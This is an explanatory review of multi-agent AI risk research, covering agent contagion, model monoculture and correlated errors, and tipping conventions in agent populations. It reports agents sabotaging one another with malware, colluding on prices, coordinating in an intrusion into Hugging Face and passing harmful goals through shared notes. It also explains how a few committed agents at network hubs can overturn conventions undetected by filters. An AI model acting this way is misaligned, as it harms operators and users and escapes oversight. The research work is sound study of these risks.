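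With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work with increasingly aggressive malware, disabled one another's accounts and disguised harmful programs as a rival's work. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out or when all but one gave up. In others the agents agreed to a truce, and in the more successful of these they apologised, removed the harmful code and asked a human to step in.

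How the runs ended depended strongly on the model. Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in the test, reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved when time ran out. But greater capability didn't simply make agents more peaceful. In some runs, Mythos agents locked the others out before reversing this and making peace.

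Contagion and disposition both contributed. All three agents were copies of one model, so they shared an inclination to interpret interference as hostility. But the conflict escalated only through contact, because each act of sabotage gave the others a real reason to retaliate. Models behaved differently in the same situation, which suggests that whether such a conflict ends depends largely on disposition. Anthropic put only copies of the same model together, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent that seeks a truce meets one that keeps escalating.

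Some of Anthropic's other experiments produced joint failures that hardly involved contagion. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another test, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity all kept requesting to run their own jobs, without any agent having to persuade another. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

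Cutting off communication between agents may not help much in such cases. Anthropic also had three to eight agents compete as sellers in a pricing game. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching public listings.

Two further tests looked at how well agents judge what others tell them. In one, an agent had to choose between routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent. In the other test, agents worked in groups of four. Some facts were known to the whole group and others to only one member, and the facts known to only one member pointed to the right answer. Groups of Mythos 5 agents found that answer in about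 85 percent of 400 trials. Groups of other models found it in only 17 to 36 percent, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

In the second result, useful information failed to spread. Anthropic warns that making agents more sceptical would reduce the first problem but worsen this one, since a sceptical agent may also dismiss a colleague who is right. That worry is reasonable for crude fixes, but Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so better judgement can evidently improve both.

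### Why harmful ideas often die out

The best counter-evidence comes from researchers who tried hard to make ideas spread. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas or goals that cause agents to pass them on once adopted. They had a language model write many versions, kept those that spread best and revised them over several generations. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson interprets their results as showing that this kind of spread is currently easy to mitigate.

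In one set of experiments, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one of them, the carrier, started out with a particular idea. Harmless ideas, such as a passion for whale conservation, spread among agents running on nearly all the models. An idea about AI supremacy over humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. When the carrier could contact only one teammate, who could contact the rest, the ideas usually spread no further than that teammate.

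Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested longer chains, in which agents met in pairs and then forgot everything about the conversation except what they had written in their files. Agents carrying an instruction to do something, such as advertise a cryptocurrency, passed it on in about half of their meetings. At that rate, the number of carriers can keep growing if each one meets more than two other agents. Broader ideologies often changed as they spread, because agents reworded them. For example, a message about American dominance ended up as a remark about the software the agents ran on.

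Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' standing instructions stopped the action instructions completely. The team then tested more than 150 new versions against warned agents, and none got past the first agent it reached. Sometimes a warned agent persuaded an agent carrying the instruction to delete it. Agents busy with a task also spread the instruction less, mainly because they forgot to mention it.

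This may not hold more widely, because the team tried to defeat the warning on only one model, Haiku 4.5, and all the instructions openly told agents to pass them on, which made them easy to recognise. Anderson adds that the ideas may have spread weakly partly because it is hard to invent ones as catchy as those that would arise naturally among agents. If an idea did become established, Papadopoulos and colleagues expect that operators would have to reset most of the agents carrying it at once, or the remaining carriers could spread it back to the others.

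Evidence from a real network supports the sceptics. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched a collection of posts up to March 2026 from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. After they removed one large spam campaign, roughly 2,000 of the remaining 700,000 or so posts seemed to be attempts to start a self-spreading idea. They found almost no sign that agents who picked up such an idea passed it to others. In the most prominent case, seven accounts wrote most of the posts, and the other accounts stopped soon after those seven did.

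Agents on Moltbook nevertheless behave much alike, which *Form Without Function* (2026) traces to shared causes. How much they posted and commented changed overnight when the platform changed the hard limits in their instructions. Their flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same and seem to come from the underlying models. The agents hardly ever argued with one another or returned one another's attention. In a network like this, a bad change to the shared instructions is probably more dangerous than a persuasive agent.

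Failures may be harder to stop from spreading through memory than through conversation. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a harmful goal it couldn't carry out, then started a second agent without that goal but with access to the first agent's notes. The second agent acted on the goal in 58 percent of runs when the researchers had stated it explicitly to the first, and in 18 percent when they had described only the first agent's values. Nothing spread when they left the goal out, so the second agent must have picked it up from the notes. In a comparison of defences, having a separate model inspect the notes reduced successful spread from 71 to 34 percent. The experiment doesn't show how often an agent would acquire such a goal by itself, because the researchers supplied it.

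Anderson points out that misbehaviour can also arise when agents are exposed to the same thing, for instance if thousands of them work in the same codebase or read the same website. This might look much like contagion in the records. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents under test coordinated during an intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts their number at about 1,200, but Anderson thinks they were probably already looking for ways to cheat when they came across one another's messages.

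## Why do agents built on similar models fail together?

AI agents that never interact can still fail together through common exposure, most obviously to the same underlying model. Researchers call reliance on the same or similar models a monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. A monoculture of models can do harm even when nothing has broken, as well as in rare disasters.

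### How a better algorithm can make hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for a simple job market. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still free. The two recruiters make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same list.

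Suppose there are three candidates. In one of the paper's models, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Let each wrong pair multiply the likelihood by 0.5 for a recruiter and by 0.46 for the algorithm, which is therefore slightly more accurate. A recruiter then puts the best candidate first 57.1 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.8 percent of the time. A firm's chance of hiring the best candidate works out as follows:

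| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.0% | 43.7% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each firm's chance of hiring the best candidate then falls from 44.2 to 43.7 percent, and the chance that the best candidate ends up without a job rises from 11.6 to 12.7 percent.

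If two firms use the same hiring algorithm and it ranks the best candidate last, both firms pass her over. With separate recruiters, a candidate whom one firm overlooks may be at the top of the other's list.

The loss in this example is small, and it depends on the algorithm being only a little better than the recruiters. A much better algorithm improves hiring even if everyone uses it. In another example from Kleinberg and Raghavan, the total quality of the people hired falls by about 4 percent. They also found that sharing a list makes no difference under one standard model of ranking errors, and that under another a firm can gain by using its competitor's list. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a somewhat larger gap. Half the applicants are highly productive, and two firms' AI agents can read either CVs or cover letters,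 which are equally informative. The share of people hired who are highly productive is 73 percent if the agents read different kinds of document and 69 percent if they read the same kind.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested the idea on real CVs in a simulated job market. Among the markets that ran on language models, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model, as the theory predicts. They did best when they used the latest models from several companies. Those models' errors were more alike than the errors of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

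Critics of monoculture often worry more about applicants whom every firm rejects. In the same study, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, but the figure shows that 20 firms gain little variety by choosing among these models.

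Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that interviews are the wrong thing to count because, if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who ends up without a job but not how many people do. They still accept that a shared list discards information, which is the main point of the 2021 proof Raghavan co-wrote. But they argue that one shared algorithm could combine many different ones and do at least as well as a diverse market, though they are unsure whether anyone could build it in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare there. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms can avoid much of the loss if they consider their competitors' likely choices instead of all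 pursuing the same top-scoring candidates.

### The risk floor

Hiring involves rivals competing for the same people. In many other systems, the outcome depends on the sum or average of what all the agents do, and similar models then cause a different problem. Suppose N agents each make an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error adds up N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², and divides the total by N²:

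variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero as more agents join. The risk floor is ρσ², which stays the same because it doesn't contain N.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) estimated a variance of 0.021 and a floor of 0.010 for language models making trading decisions. These estimates imply a correlation of about 0.48.

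| Number of agents | Variance with correlated errors | Variance with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.000021 |

If the correlation between agents' errors, ρ, is about 0.5, going from 10 agents to 1,000 removes only about a tenth of the variance in their average error. If the errors were independent, it would remove 99 percent. Even an unlimited number of the correlated agents would be no better than about two independent ones (1/ρ).

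The ceiling is similarly low on other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single model 71.8 percent, whereas a vote among independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. Reasonable disagreement is a less likely explanation for shared errors on questions of law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question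 wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best of them scored 90.5 percent.

The clearest test is in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), which collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that require a rough numerical estimate. The agents in a team had no contact before answering. Teams of 30 agents on the same model had a typical error only 1.7 percent smaller than that of a single agent, whereas unbiased and independent answers would have cut it by 74 to 79 percent. On any given question, the agents' answers scattered independently around the same wrong number, so averaging them removed the scatter but not the shared error.

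Fortuna and Bertalanič then let the agents debate. Three rounds reduced the disagreement within teams by 93 percent but left the shared error almost unchanged, so the increased agreement was poor evidence of accuracy. The models were fairly small, and stronger ones may well give the same wrong numbers less often.

The floor describes the spread of the average error, and it can understate how often all the models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) reports that 67 models all gave wrong answers to the same 5.2 percent of mathematics problems, when the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.3 percent. The 5.2 percent figure is based on only 17 such problems, so the true rate could be from 3 to 8 percent. Still, a safety margin that an engineer calculates from pairs of models may be too small for simultaneous failure, the case that matters most.

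### The trading experiments

Ross and colleagues split each trading decision into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. For example, a sensible agent buys a share worth $120 when it trades at $100. The non-corrective part is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion. The variance and correlation above refer to the non-corrective part.

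The researchers gave 7 models the same 64 market scenarios, which varied in the gap, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, subtracted what the gap explained, and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. The more capable the two models in a pair were, the more their remainders moved together. This held whether the researchers measured capability by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by people's votes on the models' answers.

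Agents then traded a single asset in a simulated market alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to 90 after two thirds. As agents replaced noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely. When only agents traded, the average gap between the two was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but traded the most cautiously, so it corrected the price more slowly. The agents' similarity did no damage here, because they all acted on sound information.

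In the last experiment, every agent read eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. Errors now rose with the share of agents, and in all-agent markets they were five to seven times as high as in markets with only noise traders. Every agent order had pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but with false comments only 68 percent of Gemini's orders did, 54 percent of Haiku's and 42 percent of Sonnet's.

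Ross and colleagues use the term "capability paradox" for the combined result, in which better models can make a system worse. The experiments support parts of that argument much better than they support the whole.

The evidence for a link between capability and correlation is weaker than the p-value of 0.001 suggests, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and each model appears in six pairs. One weak model that answered almost at random would correlate poorly with the other six and could create much of the trend by itself. A fairer test would shuffle the capability scores among the seven models many times and count how often an equally strong trend appears by chance.

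A high correlation can also reflect sound reasoning rather than a shared mistake. Two competent traders who read the same analyst's note will react similarly, and that reaction counts as non-corrective. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the non-corrective part can include well-reasoned behaviour. The floor is the product of correlation and variance, so if stronger models have more correlated but much smaller errors, their floor is lower. The paper reports one floor for the whole panel, not separate floors for weak and strong models.

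The simulated markets had just five runs per condition with sound information and three with false comments. All the agents in each market ran on the same model, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture would have held up better. A mixture might have done no better, because every agent read the same false comments, which could have led even very different models to make the same errors. The agents also began with identical holdings and ran out of cash or shares at about the same time, which made them act alike for a reason unrelated to their training. Most of the models were small or cheap versions, and all were weaker than the best available in 2026. A stronger model might notice that eight unanimous comments contradict the data, or it might be persuaded by them, as Sonnet apparently was.

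### Where the shared errors come from

Ross and colleagues found no significant evidence that models from the same provider were more alike than models from different providers. They conclude that buying from more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated failure. Kim and colleagues, however, had reported that a shared provider and a shared architecture make errors more similar. The disagreement matters because using several providers is the easiest form of diversity for an organisation to buy.

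Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, the two models picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Sharing a provider added 2.2 percentage points. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a provider added 6.6 points and sharing an architecture added 7.6.

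More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 5 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 13.5 points on the smaller one when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four companies, but their panel had seven. Whichever seven they used, only three pairs came from the same company, which would make a provider effect of the size Kim and colleagues found nearly impossible to detect. Kim and colleagues couldn't confirm the effect either in their own smaller set of 20 models, which rated CVs. Both studies are consistent with a small provider effect and a larger effect of capability.

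*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence on capability. Accurate models often agree because they are often right. For example, two independent models that are each 90 percent accurate will both be correct on 81 percent of questions. The researchers therefore built a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance at each model's accuracy and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The mistakes grew more similar from the weakest group to the strongest, a trend that a shared developer can't explain.

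It is still unclear why capable models converge. Developers train them on overlapping text and then tune them to follow instructions and please human raters, which may push them towards the same style of answer. Goel and colleagues found that the trend was stronger in models tuned this way. They also found that harder questions explained little of it and that a different architecture might not reduce it much. Errors in the answer key could play some part, because two accurate models would both be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong, but results changed little when Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the suspect questions from their test. Separating the causes would require training models that differ in only one respect, which none of these studies did.

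Even if models from different families make less similar errors, the benefit can be small. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one way of reading them, errors had a correlation of 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. They tested this difference by shuffling family labels across whole models, which avoids treating pairs as independent. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent, and with another method it was slightly higher.

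Their formula explains why. If two models wrongly accept false claims at the same rate p, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both accept a false claim with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Lower correlation shrinks only the second term. The p² term remains because models that are often wrong will sometimes be wrong together by coincidence. Pairing a model with a different but less accurate one can therefore leave an organisation no safer.

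A company's name may be a poor guide to how a model works. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates how differently two models arrive at their answers. Pairs that differed more on this measure failed together less often, even after adjusting for capability. If this result holds up, organisations could choose models by testing them side by side rather than by counting suppliers.

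### Are more capable models riskier together?

By the same formula, two weak models that are each wrong on 30 percent of claims, with an error correlation of 0.2, fail together on 13.2 percent of claims. Two strong models that are each wrong on 10 percent, with a correlation of 0.6, fail together on 6.4 percent. The strong pair is safer, even though its errors are three times as correlated.

The models in the strong pair are more accurate than those in the weak pair, but the second model is a worse check on the first. It repeats 64 percent of the first model's errors, compared with 44 percent in the weak pair. An organisation that sees accuracy improve and then relies on one model to catch another's mistakes will catch a smaller share of them. If it also gives the agents larger decisions or removes human reviewers, the total harm could rise even though each agent is better. More capable models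 can therefore make a system riskier, mainly because people entrust more to them. The evidence so far doesn't show that capability alone has this effect.

Rare, severe failures are a harder case because they can happen even when the average error rate is low. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two economists at the US Federal Reserve, extends the risk floor to the worst losses from a fleet of agents that share a model. In the paper's theory, neither a larger fleet nor better monitoring removes the floor. Removing it requires preventing the harmful action or limiting dependence on the shared model beforehand. The paper's numbers are illustrations, so a regulator can't use the theory to work out how high the floor is. In a real market, its height would also depend on the model companies' market shares.

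### When agreement is an advantage

All these studies treat similarity as a fixed property of the models, but agents can also become more or less alike on purpose. Ballestero and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with 16 models and 301 people. They asked for answers on 12 open topics, such as a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. One group could name anything. Another earned a reward for matching an unknown partner, and another for differing from one. The table gives how often two answers agreed:

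| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name anything | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The agreement in the top row is called primary monoculture, because the task gave no reason to agree. The changes in the rows below are called strategic monoculture, because the models adjusted their answers to the goal. The models chose the number 1 about 6 percent of the time when asked for any positive number, and 79 percent of the time when they had to match a partner.

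The models did much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. When they were asked to differ, their written reasoning was mostly sensible, since they looked for obscure answers. But copies of one model that reason in the same way can easily settle on the same obscure answer, much as many of Anthropic's agents gave their code the same name. Two agents that each picked a letter at random would differ 25 times out of 26 without any reasoning.

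Agreement helps when agents benefit from doing the same thing, such as using the same data format, meeting point or way to label shipments. Copies of one model are close to ideal for this. Agreement also helps when the shared judgement is correct and speed matters, as in the simulated market with sound information. It can even help the people whom the agents judge. In the job market of Kim and colleagues, applicants who found work got jobs they ranked higher when all firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates could choose among several offers. A shared model also reduced the advantage of sending out many applications. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and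 correct in one algorithm than in many.

Agreement is harmful when agents compete for limited places, check one another, or all depend on information that may be false. Making the agents more random is a partial remedy. When Ballestero and colleagues raised the setting that controls how much a model's output varies, the models became better at differing from one another but worse at matching. People were still better at differing, even when the models were at the highest setting. Having each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random worked better, reducing agreement between copies to 12 percent.

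## How few committed agents can overturn a convention?

Two agents that must match each other's answer in a single attempt can only guess. If agents meet many partners and remember what happened, a whole population can settle on one answer without anyone choosing it. That answer becomes a convention, which members follow mainly because the others do, such as driving on the left or writing the day before the month. Nobody is in charge of defending a convention that arose this way, and a small group that keeps doing something else may be able to replace it.

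### The naming game

Researchers study conventions with a simple exercise called the naming game. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran it with groups of 24 AI agents, all on the same language model:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent names a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. The program shuffles the list every time, so agents can't coordinate by taking the first item.
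3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's memory records both choices and the result, and drops the oldest entry once it holds five.

The agents don't know that they belong to a group, and they earn nothing for general agreement. Early matches are rare, but agents nearly always repeat a letter after a match and switch after a failure. A letter that gets slightly ahead by luck therefore produces more matches, and each match makes two agents more likely to use it again. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing among all 26 letters.

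Populations settled on some letters far more often than others, even when the agents had no initial preference. When agents running on Llama 3.1 could choose only Q or M, they started out choosing each about half the time, so a test of a single agent with an empty memory would have shown no bias. The bias appeared once the agents had a history. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85 percent of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Ashery and colleagues call the letter that populations favour the strong convention and the other the weak one.

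In a large population, even a small bias can decide the outcome. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents chose between two words with social meaning. When agents based on GPT-4o chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 60 percent of runs with 3 agents, 72 percent with 10, 98 percent with 100 and all of them with 1,000. A few lucky matches can make either word win in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so the bias in how agents respond to their histories decides the result.

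The group size at which the winning word became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". A trial with two dozen agents may therefore give the wrong idea of what thousands will do.

### The human benchmark

Critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns an established convention. A committed agent always promotes the same option. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured critical mass in people. They recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Random pairs tried to give the same name to a pictured face, earning money for a match and losing some for a mismatch. Once a group had settled on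 a name, the researchers sent in confederates who insisted on a different one.

In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent of members, an average of only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, between 72 and 100 percent of the other members were using it. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent. In one pair of groups that differed by a single confederate, the minority succeeded only in the group with the extra one.

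The change is so sudden because converts help to make further converts. Centola and colleagues assume that people remember their partners' recent choices and play the name they have met most often. Let C be the committed share of the group and x the share of everyone else who already uses the new name. The chance that the next partner uses it is

y = C + (1 − C)x

A memory of about 12 meetings fitted the participants' behaviour well. We can assume that people switch if they met the new name in more than six of those meetings, and toss a coin if they met it in exactly six. Suppose 25 percent of the population is committed. At first, the others meet the new name three times in twelve on average, but by chance about 3 percent of them meet it often enough to switch. This makes the new name more common, so the converted share of the others grows to about 5 percent, then 7 percent, and eventually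 to everyone. If only 20 percent are committed, the first step converts about 1 percent of the others, and the process stops below 2 percent. The threshold in this simplified calculation is about 24 percent, close to the 24.3 percent that Centola and colleagues' simulations gave for large populations.

The critical mass rises with the number of past meetings people remember, because a chance majority is less likely among twelve meetings than among four. It stays well below half even when people remember more than 100 meetings. Centola and colleagues therefore warn against treating 25 percent as a universal constant.

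### From one agent in 48 to a majority

Ashery and colleagues repeated the test with AI agents and only two letters. They filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one letter, then added committed agents that always played the other. The critical mass ranged from 2 percent with Llama 3 (1 agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent with Llama 2 (16 agents in a group of 24). With Llama 3.1, the weak convention collapsed without any committed agents.

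This range partly reflects which letter the population had settled on, since a strong convention takes more committed agents to overturn than a weak one. The Llama 3 agents also remembered only three meetings, while the others remembered five, which probably made their conventions easier to overturn. Even so, the range is so wide that the human figure can't be used to predict the threshold for a population of AI agents, and so wide that an operator could make a stable convention fragile just by moving the population to a new model.

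### Hubs, random positions and the edge of the network

In all of these experiments the population was well-mixed, meaning that every member could interact with every other, which is true of few real systems. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the first study to measure critical mass among language-model agents on a network.

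They didn't run live models. For each of four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4), they used tables that Flint and colleagues had extracted, which give the probability of each word for every possible memory of up to five meetings. This let them simulate up to 100,000 agents. They used eleven pairs of words and four structures:

- a well-mixed population
- a network with large hubs, where about half the members have four or five connections and a few have up to 100
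- a nearly even network, where everyone has at least four connections and few have many more
- a regular network, where everyone has exactly four neighbours

To measure critical mass, they started 10,000 agents on one word and committed some of them to the other. They ran each committed share 200 times and looked for the smallest share that overturned the convention in at least half the runs. On the two networks where members differ in degree, they also varied where the committed agents sat. The table gives the median critical mass over all models and words:

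| Position of the committed agents | Network with large hubs | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected members | 260 (2.6%) | 640 (6.4%) |
| Random members | 1,600 (16.0%) | 1,280 (12.8%) |
| Least-connected members | 3,490 (34.9%) | 1,540 (15.4%) |

In the network with large hubs, an attacker who can choose which positions to take needs about a sixth as many agents as one who can't. Regardless of the model or the words, placing committed agents at hubs worked at least as well as placing them at random, and random placement worked at least as well as using the least-connected positions.

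The reason seems to be that hubs interact more often. At each step the simulation picks a connection at random and the agents at its two ends meet, so an agent with 50 connections has ten times as many meetings as one with five. In the network with large hubs, the best-connected 2.5 percent of agents have about 55 connections each, while the average is 8.6, so they have about 16 percent of all connection ends (2.5 × 55 / 8.6). With random placement, 16 percent of members must be committed, and they also have about 16 percent of the ends. The 3,490 least-connected agents, nearly all with four connections, have between 16 and 17 percent. A similar estimate for the nearly even network gives about 13 percent for all three placements.

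This rough calculation from medians suggests that the critical quantity is the committed agents' share of all meetings rather than their share of the population. If so, a well-connected agent that seldom met anyone would have little power. The number of meetings each agent has also depends on the rule for who meets whom. If every agent started the same number of meetings, each with a random neighbour, the paper's equations imply that the best-connected agents would have about 5 times as many meetings as the least-connected group, instead of nearly 13 times.

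Committed agents at hubs leave a network running, whereas earlier models showed that removing hubs breaks it apart. The agents just keep using a permitted word, without sending malicious instructions or tampering with other agents, so a filter that looks for harmful messages would not detect them.

### Why fixed neighbours matter

Structure affects critical mass even when the committed agents sit at random positions. These are the median percentages for each model, depending on whether the established convention was the strong or the weak one:

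| Model | Established convention | Well-mixed | Large hubs | Four fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strong | 16.6 | 15.4 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | Weak | 10.2 | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| Phi-4 | Strong | 28.8 | 21.1 | 12.8 |
| Phi-4 | Weak | 26.2 | 18.6 | 10.2 |
| QwQ-32B | Strong | 43.5 | 37.1 | 42.2 |
| QwQ-32B | Weak | 23.0 | 14.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | Strong | 23.7 | 25.6 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | Weak | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

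In a well-mixed population of 10,000 Phi-4 agents, where any agent can interact with any other, overturning a strong convention would take about 2,880 committed agents. If each agent interacted with only four others, it would take about 1,280. Well-mixed tests also overstated robustness for GPT-4o, for Phi-4's weak conventions and for QwQ's weak conventions. They understated it for Llama's strong conventions, and there was no clear trend for Llama's weak conventions or QwQ's strong ones. Passaro and colleagues therefore say only that well-mixed tests "can" overstate robustness.

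In a sparse network, agents have few neighbours and keep meeting the same ones. To separate these two effects, Passaro and colleagues ran a control in which they redrew all the connections before every meeting but kept each agent's number of connections the same. According to their equations, a regular network redrawn this way behaves exactly like a well-mixed population, however few neighbours each agent has. So the gap between the well-mixed column and the last column must come from meeting the same neighbours repeatedly.

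Chance clusters of committed agents are a likely explanation. If 12.8 percent of agents are committed and sit at random, about 8 percent of all members have at least two committed agents among their four neighbours. These members keep meeting the new word in half or more of their interactions, so they convert early and add to the pressure on their own neighbours. In a well-mixed population, everyone meets the new word equally often in the long run, so it has no such group to spread from. This doesn't explain why Llama shows the opposite pattern.

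Passaro and colleagues used the reshuffling control mainly to study how conventions form. Large well-mixed populations of Llama agents never settled on either "young" or "old", while those on the regular and nearly even networks agreed in every run. When the researchers reshuffled the connections, agreement disappeared, so it depended on agents keeping the same neighbours. For the pair "more" and "less", a well-mixed population of 200 agents needed an average of 188,700 rounds to agree, compared with 87 on the regular network. But with 5,000 or more agents, no network produced agreement on that pair.

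Agents usually take longer to agree when they keep the same neighbours, because small groups settle on different words and then have to resolve the conflict. For one pair of words, QwQ agents took twelve times as long on the regular network as in a well-mixed population. Network structure can also change which word wins. In large well-mixed populations of GPT-4o agents, "she" always beat "he", but on a regular network of 100,000 agents "he" won every time. An operator who changes which agents talk to each other might therefore change the convention as well as the critical mass.

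### How far the numbers carry

The thresholds vary widely around the medians. With Llama's weak conventions, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the convention for six of the nine word pairs that Passaro and colleagues could test. In 15 conditions, all with Llama, the established convention collapsed without any committed agents. In 27 others, at least 95 percent of agents had to be committed. Even at hubs, where the median is 2.6 percent, the mean is 9.0 percent because some conventions are very hard to overturn.

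Results from different studies are also hard to compare because the committed agents had different amounts of time. For most of their models, Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned only if it fell within 30 rounds, while Passaro and colleagues let their simulations run for up to 100,000. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) shows the importance of time most clearly. In its simulation, which doesn't use language models, ordinary agents copy the majority of their neighbours, while committed agents move through the network by swapping places with the agents next to them. In many set-ups, the new convention always took over eventually, so the size of the minority affected only how long this took, and movement sped it up more than anything else. AI agents can change partners easily, so a critical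 mass measured with committed agents in fixed positions may overestimate how many are needed when they move around.

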